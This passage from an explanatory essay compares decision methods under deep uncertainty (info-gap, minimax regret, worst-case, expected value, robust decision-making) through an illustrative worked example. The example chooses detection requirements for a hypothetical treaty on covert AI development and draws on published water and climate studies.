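Ben-Haim also denies that the method is inherently local. If an option's robustness is small, people can trust the option only near the estimate, but if its robustness is large, they can trust it over a wide range. The analyst decides what counts as large. Much of Sniedovich's criticism therefore still applies to the treaty, since drafters cannot judge whether 1.67 is large without some idea of how far estimates of g tend to miss, and that information has to come from outside the method.

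His third argument is that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even when nobody knows the probabilities. As evidence, he cites studies that found robust strategies among foraging animals and in financial markets, where competitors with better strategies would drive out those with worse ones. In the treaty example, the claim always holds if g is the only unknown. Whatever the probabilities, g is at least as likely to be below 8 as below 6.25, so the strict requirement is at least as likely as the middle one to meet the 90 percent standard. The argument can fail when N is also uncertain, because the ranking then depends on N. It also leaves out cost.

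### Where the method helps

The robustness scores depend on the best estimate of g, which is 3 here, but the limits of 3.33, 6.25 and 8 do not, so drafters should publish the limits alongside the scores. Each delegation can then compare the limits with its own forecast of g. A delegation that is confident g will stay below 5 can accept the middle requirement, one that expects 7 needs the strict requirement, and one that expects 10 should reject all three unless the parties lower the standard.

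With two unknown quantities, drafters must decide how quickly to widen the range for each. If they divide N by the same factor by which they multiply g, the three requirements tolerate errors of 7, 69 and 113 percent in both at once, compared with 11, 108 and 167 percent when only g is wrong. Since experts know even less about N than about g, the range for N should probably widen faster, which would lower the tolerated errors further. Ben-Haim says the choice of ranges depends on the available information and the analyst's judgment.

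The method also helps people decide what to improve. In *Policy neutrality and uncertainty* (2015), written for intelligence analysts, Ben-Haim distinguishes between reducing ignorance and reducing the damage it can do. He thinks the second needs more attention. Treaty parties could pay for better forecasts of g, or for inspections that still work if the forecasts are wrong.

For example, if better inspections raised the middle requirement's annual detection chance from 60 to 70 percent, the highest tolerable g would rise from 6.25 to 11.1. The requirement would then meet the 90 percent standard even at g = 10, where the strict one fails. Drafters could compare the cost of better inspections with the strict requirement's extra 30 points of cost.

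## Comparing the methods' answers and settling on a requirement

The worked example now has five sets of answers, and they disagree. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Method | What it compares | Loose | Middle | Strict | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rule | Largest loss | 102 | 80 | 70 | Strict |
| Expected-value rule, with weights of 50, 30 and 20% | Average loss | 35.5 | 26.9 | 46.6 | Middle, though other weights favour loose or strict |
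| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 32 | 10 | 35 | Middle |
| Robust decision-making | Futures passed, out of nine | 5 | 6 | 7 | Left to the parties: strict gains one future over middle at four times the cost |
| Info-gap analysis, before cost | Largest tolerable error in g | 11% | 108% | 167% | Strict |

The strict requirement ranks first in the last two rows because those rows measure only whether inspectors find a project in time and leave out the requirement's burden of 40 points.

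Drafters can account for the burden by counting the takeoff models in which total loss stays under a limit. With a limit of 30 points, the middle requirement passes in two models, the loose one in one and the strict one in none. With a limit of 50, each requirement passes in two. With a limit of 75, the strict requirement passes in all three and the others in two. In *Robustness Metrics*, a study of why such methods disagree, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) note that a count of acceptable outcomes can be anything from relaxed to very cautious, depending on the limit.

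The worst-case rule and minimax regret both judge a requirement by a single cell in its row, and people sometimes confuse them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that they make the same choice only in special cases. They agree, for example, when the best available loss is the same in every column, because each regret is then the loss minus the same constant. In the worked example the best losses differ, and only the worst-case rule counts the 70 points of loss that no requirement can avoid in the software-driven model.

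The three rules that use total loss differ only on whether to choose strict over middle. Choosing strict reduces the loss by 10 points if the software-driven model is true, but increases it by 29 points in the gradual model and 24 in the compute-limited one. The worst-case rule favors strict because it leaves out those two increases. Minimax regret favors middle. The expected-value rule favors strict only if the software-driven model has at least about a 71 percent chance of being right.

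Parties that can't agree on a rule could look for a requirement that does fairly well under every rule they are considering. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) takes this approach to setting prices. Treaty drafters could measure how far each requirement falls short of the best one under each rule.

| Rule | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 32 | 10 | 0 |
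| Minimax regret | 22 | 0 | 25 |
| Average with equal weights | 13 | 0 | 14 |

The middle requirement is never more than 10 points short, which is a decent argument for it, although somebody still has to decide which rules belong in the table.

### Studies that ran several methods on one problem

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) applied info-gap analysis and robust decision-making to the same choice between greenhouse gas emissions paths. In its model, a major Atlantic current could collapse if carbon dioxide passed an unknown threshold, which governments could learn about over time. The two methods led to similar but not identical recommendations. The methods differed in the order of their steps and in how they treated gains, losses and vague probabilities.

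Sniedovich, the critic of info-gap analysis, reviewed a draft of that study in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). The draft tested four strategies against 2,662 combinations of values, giving 10,648 results. That is few enough for a computer to calculate them all, so Sniedovich saw no reason to measure robustness only around a best estimate. He also could not check the results, because the draft did not specify how the model calculated each strategy's payoff. His advice to calculate every result suits a treaty with three requirements even better.

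According to Hall and colleagues' draft, neither method strictly ranks the options, and both leave people to judge the trade-offs. Sniedovich objected that Ben-Haim tells readers in his books to choose the most robust option. If Hall and colleagues are right, some of the agreement between the methods' results may come from the analysts, since the same people interpreted both sets.

#### Testing a herd of 250 animals

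The methods agreed more on the problem most like treaty inspection. Troffaes and Gosling asked how many animals border officials should test in an imported herd of 250. In their example, missing an infection costs 10 million units and destroying an infected herd costs 100,000. Testing costs rise steeply with the number of animals tested, reaching 81,000 for ten.

They solved the problem in three ways:

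- The expected-value rule says to test ten animals if the average estimate of the chance that an animal is infected is 0.16 percent. The expected loss is then about 3 million.
- Info-gap analysis also says to test ten if the expected loss must not exceed 3 million. That choice tolerates an infection chance of up to 0.148 percent.
- A third method discards a number of tests only if another number is better under every probability distribution in the allowed range. With infection chances of up to 0.148 percent, it leaves every number from one to ten.

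Troffaes and Gosling do not find the agreement very surprising, because the first two calculations assume a similar level of danger. The average in one (0.16 percent) is close to the upper limit in the other (0.148 percent). An official whose average estimate was 0.02 percent would test only two animals. Two methods can therefore agree because the analyst gave them equally pessimistic inputs, so treaty drafters should check the inputs before relying on such agreement.

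#### Ten measures compared

McPhail and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They used ten measures of robustness to rank the options in three water-management problems: water supply in Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on the Waas, an invented river based on part of the Rhine delta. They then counted how often each pair of measures put two options in the same order. The last two columns give the share of option pairs on which two rules agreed.

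| Problem | Options | Futures | Minimax regret and equal-weight average | Minimax regret and worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide, water supply | 72 | 125 | 95% | 46% |
| Lake Como, flooding | 19 | 28 | 95% | 98% |
| Lake Como, irrigation | 19 | 28 | 94% | 90% |
| Waas, flood damage | 11 | 3,000 | 100% | 98% |
| Waas, casualties | 11 | 3,000 | 89% | 89% |

Minimax regret and a plain average agreed almost everywhere, and the worst-case rule agreed with them except in Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide options had zero reliability in their worst future, so the worst-case rule ranked them as equal, while the other rules could still rank them differently. So much of the disagreement there probably comes from ties rather than opposite rankings.

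Two rules can rank most pairs of options the same way and still pick different winners. Seventy-two options make 2,556 pairs, so rules that agree on 95 percent of them still differ on about 128, and the two best options could be one of those pairs.

The same count for the treaty involves only three pairs. Minimax regret and the equal-weight average agree on all three. Minimax regret and the worst-case rule agree on only one, ranking middle above loose.

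To explain such results, McPhail and colleagues divide each measure into three steps. An analyst converts the raw results, for instance into regrets, then chooses which futures to count, then combines the results into one number. Two measures usually agree if their steps are alike and the options keep roughly the same order across futures. In the three water problems, the way of combining results made the most difference. In the treaty example, the order of the options matters more, because the loose requirement is best and the strict one worst in the gradual model, and this order reverses completely in the software-driven model.

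McPhail and colleagues left info-gap analysis out of their comparison because it tests options only around one expected future, which they consider unsuitable for deep uncertainty. Roach, Kapelan and colleagues (2016) included it in *Comparison of robust optimization and info-gap methods for water resource management* to contrast this local method with one that covers the whole range of futures. McPhail and colleagues summarise the work as showing that the choice of measure can greatly influence the trade-offs planners face.

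#### How cautious each rule turns out to be

Regret measures seem to agree with each other more than with other measures. Herman, Reed and colleagues (2015), in *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?*, compared two regret measures with two measures that count acceptable results. According to McPhail and colleagues, the choice of measure could change the decision significantly, but the two regret measures tended to agree. Rennels and colleagues found much the same with their 100 climate models. The path with the smallest average regret is nearly identical to the path with the smallest maximum regret until 2050. After that, carbon dioxide removals take several more decades to exceed emissions on the path with the smallest average regret.

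The worst-case rule is often more cautious than minimax regret, as it is in the treaty example. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) tested bus maintenance decisions at levels of caution from 0, where the planner treats estimated probabilities as exact, to 1. The best level was 0.36 under the worst-case rule and 0.1 under minimax regret. So a planner using minimax regret would still allow for error in the estimates, but much less of it.

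Choosing by averages can also lead to a cautious decision. Römer, Huang and Römer (2025) combined the temperature projections of many climate models with an economic model. Maximising expected welfare across all the climate models led to full decarbonisation from 2075 onwards, although only 30 percent of them gave this result when used alone. A few models with very high damage can change an average a lot. Similarly, with treaty weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the middle requirement has the lowest average loss, even though it is the best choice only in the compute-limited model, which has a weight of 30 percent.

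Römer and colleagues also found that concern for robustness increased the recommended cuts, while giving more weight to climate models with a better historical record reduced them. Treaty drafters can't weight takeoff models this way, because none has a historical record.

Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, applied five measures to European energy policy and advised analysts to use several. They found it especially useful to report the average result separately from the spread around it. In the treaty example, losses vary by 97 points under the loose requirement, 69 under the middle one and 30 under the strict one. Someone who saw only the spread would choose the strict requirement, whose losses are steady partly because it is burdensome under every takeoff model.

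The studies do not identify a best method. Most of them concern water or climate, where analysts can test their models against measurements, so they are weak evidence about how often the methods would agree on AI.

### Two governments with different costs

The analysis so far has used one table of losses, which assumes that the parties value outcomes in the same way. Savage's rule for groups also assumed shared values, though it let members hold different beliefs. Two governments could accept the same three takeoff models and the same rule, and still disagree because inspections burden one of them more.

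Suppose the first government has the losses used so far, with inspection costs of 2, 10 and 40 points. The second agrees about the harm from missed projects but puts inspection costs at 2, 30 and 80, because it keeps its military AI work in the same data centres as its civilian work. Its losses are as follows.

| Requirement | Gradual model | Compute-limited model | Software-driven model |
|---|---|---|---|
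| Loose | 5 | 42 | 102 |
| Middle | 31 | 38 | 100 |
| Strict | 80 | 82 | 110 |

The smallest losses in the columns are 5, 38 and 100. Subtracting each from the losses in its column gives the second government a maximum regret of 4 for the loose requirement, 26 for the middle one and 75 for the strict one, so it prefers the loose requirement, while the first government prefers the middle one.

A simple compromise is to score each requirement by the larger of the two governments' maximum regrets, then choose the requirement with the lowest score.

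| Requirement | First government | Second government | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 32 | 4 | 32 |
| Middle | 10 | 26 | 26 |
| Strict | 35 | 75 | 75 |

The compromise rule selects the middle requirement only because it protects whichever government would be worse off. Adding the two governments' regrets would not have decided between loose and middle, because the total is 36 for both. Moving from loose to middle lowers the first government's regret by 22 points and raises the second's by the same amount.

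#### Comparable scales

The compromise depends on a point mattering equally to both governments. If a point mattered 25 percent more to the second government, its regret of 26 would count as 32.5, and the loose requirement, with a regret of 32, would be the better choice.

No measurement can settle this exchange rate. A government can check its own scores by restating them as gambles, but that only shows how it weighs its own losses against each other. The two governments could agree to set the loss from having no treaty at 100 for each, but this common reference point would be fair only if having no treaty were equally bad for both.

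They could also divide each government's regrets by its own largest regret, so that both scales run from 0 to 1. The larger of the two governments' scaled regrets is then 0.91 for the loose requirement, 0.35 for the middle one and 1 for the strict one, so the middle requirement wins more clearly. The units no longer matter, but the result now depends on how much each government dislikes its worst option. Adding a proposal that one government finds unbearable would shrink its scaled regrets for all the other options.

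#### Truthful losses

The compromise also gives both governments a reason to lie, because exaggerations too small to look absurd can change which requirement is chosen. If the second government claimed a loss of 37 points instead of 30 under the middle requirement, its regret for that requirement would rise to 33, and the loose requirement would be chosen. The first government could respond by adding 10 points to its estimate of the harm under the loose requirement in the software-driven model, which would raise its regret for the loose requirement to 42 and make the middle requirement the choice again.

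Trial inspections at a few sites could expose some exaggeration, because the parties would see how long the visits took and which records the inspectors needed. The trials would not show how much harm a leaked secret would do, and most of the exaggeration would probably be about that harm.

#### The list of options again

The second government could also get its way without lying. The strict requirement is worse for it than the loose one under every takeoff model, so it could reasonably ask to drop the strict requirement from the list. The first government would not have chosen that requirement anyway. But dropping it lowers the first government's maximum regret for the loose requirement from 32 to 24, because the lowest loss in the software-driven model rises from 70 to 80. The second government's regret for the middle requirement stays at 26, so the compromise switches to the loose requirement.

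With two governments, drafters should therefore discard a dominated option only if it is dominated in both tables.

#### Lowering the cost instead

The middle requirement may still fail as a compromise. In the software-driven model, the second government loses 100 points under it, the same as with no treaty. If its leaders came to believe that model, they would have little reason to sign.

It may be better to redesign the inspections. If the middle requirement's burden on the second government fell from 30 points to below 19, that government would prefer it to the loose one out of self-interest. The governments would then not need a compromise, comparable scales or honest reports about the difference. Moving the military work to separate buildings or using sensors that reveal less might achieve this. But the separate buildings would also need some inspection, or they would be the obvious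 place for a covert project.

### A checklist for a proposed requirement

A minister or legislator who has to approve a detection requirement can't repeat the whole analysis, but can ask the analysts four questions. The example answers are for the middle requirement, which minimax regret selects using the first government's losses.

#### Which states of the world did the drafters include?

The analysis should list every takeoff model, say who proposed it, and repeat the calculation with each one removed. The middle requirement is still chosen when any one of the three models is removed, but not when the faster model described earlier is added. The analysis should also vary the cost of inspections.

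Software can do much of this work. For example, the *rapid.robustness.analysis package* has functions that show how the ranking of options changes with a different set of scenarios or a different measure. The package also scores how similarly two measures rank the options, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In the worked example, minimax regret and the worst-case rule would score about −0.33.

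#### Who set the losses?

Each government should score its own burdens and publish its own table. A single joint table would hide the fact that one government scored the burden of the middle requirement at 10 points and the other at 30. Both should also record their scores before anyone runs the calculation, because officials who have already seen which requirement comes out best can adjust a few numbers to change the result.

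#### Which single change flips the choice?

For each important number, analysts should report the crossover value, at which a different requirement becomes the best one. In a climate study described by the EDHEC Climate Institute, one such number governed how steeply damage rises with temperature. Its crossover value was very close to the value in a standard model, and a slightly higher value than the model's would have favoured much faster cuts in emissions. The study concluded that research on this number would be the most relevant to policy.

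In the worked example, the crossovers are as follows.

| Quantity | Value used | Value at which the choice changes | New choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the strict requirement | 40 | Below 27.5 | Strict |
| Cost of the middle requirement | 10 | Above 32 | Loose |
| Harm under the middle requirement in the software-driven model | 70 | Above 92 | Loose |

The cost of the strict requirement needs the smallest change to reverse the choice, a fall of 12.5 points. Most of that cost comes from the 30 percent risk that strict inspections prevent an agreement. If the true risk were 17 percent, the strict requirement would be the better choice. The 30 percent figure is a guess about politics, and diplomats could probably improve it by asking their counterparts what they would accept. That is much easier than improving a forecast of AI takeoff.

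#### Where does every option fail?

All three requirements miss the 90 percent standard in two of the nine futures from the stress test, so no method of choosing among them can help there. In both futures, algorithms improve tenfold a year and the dangerous capability needs no more than a million chips at signing.

The treaty's drafters should state what would meet the strict requirement. An annual detection chance of 54 percent would be enough in the future that starts at a million chips, but inspectors would need just over 68 percent in the one that starts at 100,000. If inspections can't be that good, the treaty has to rely on something else in those futures, such as slowing the spread of new algorithms, and the drafters should name that measure and estimate its cost.
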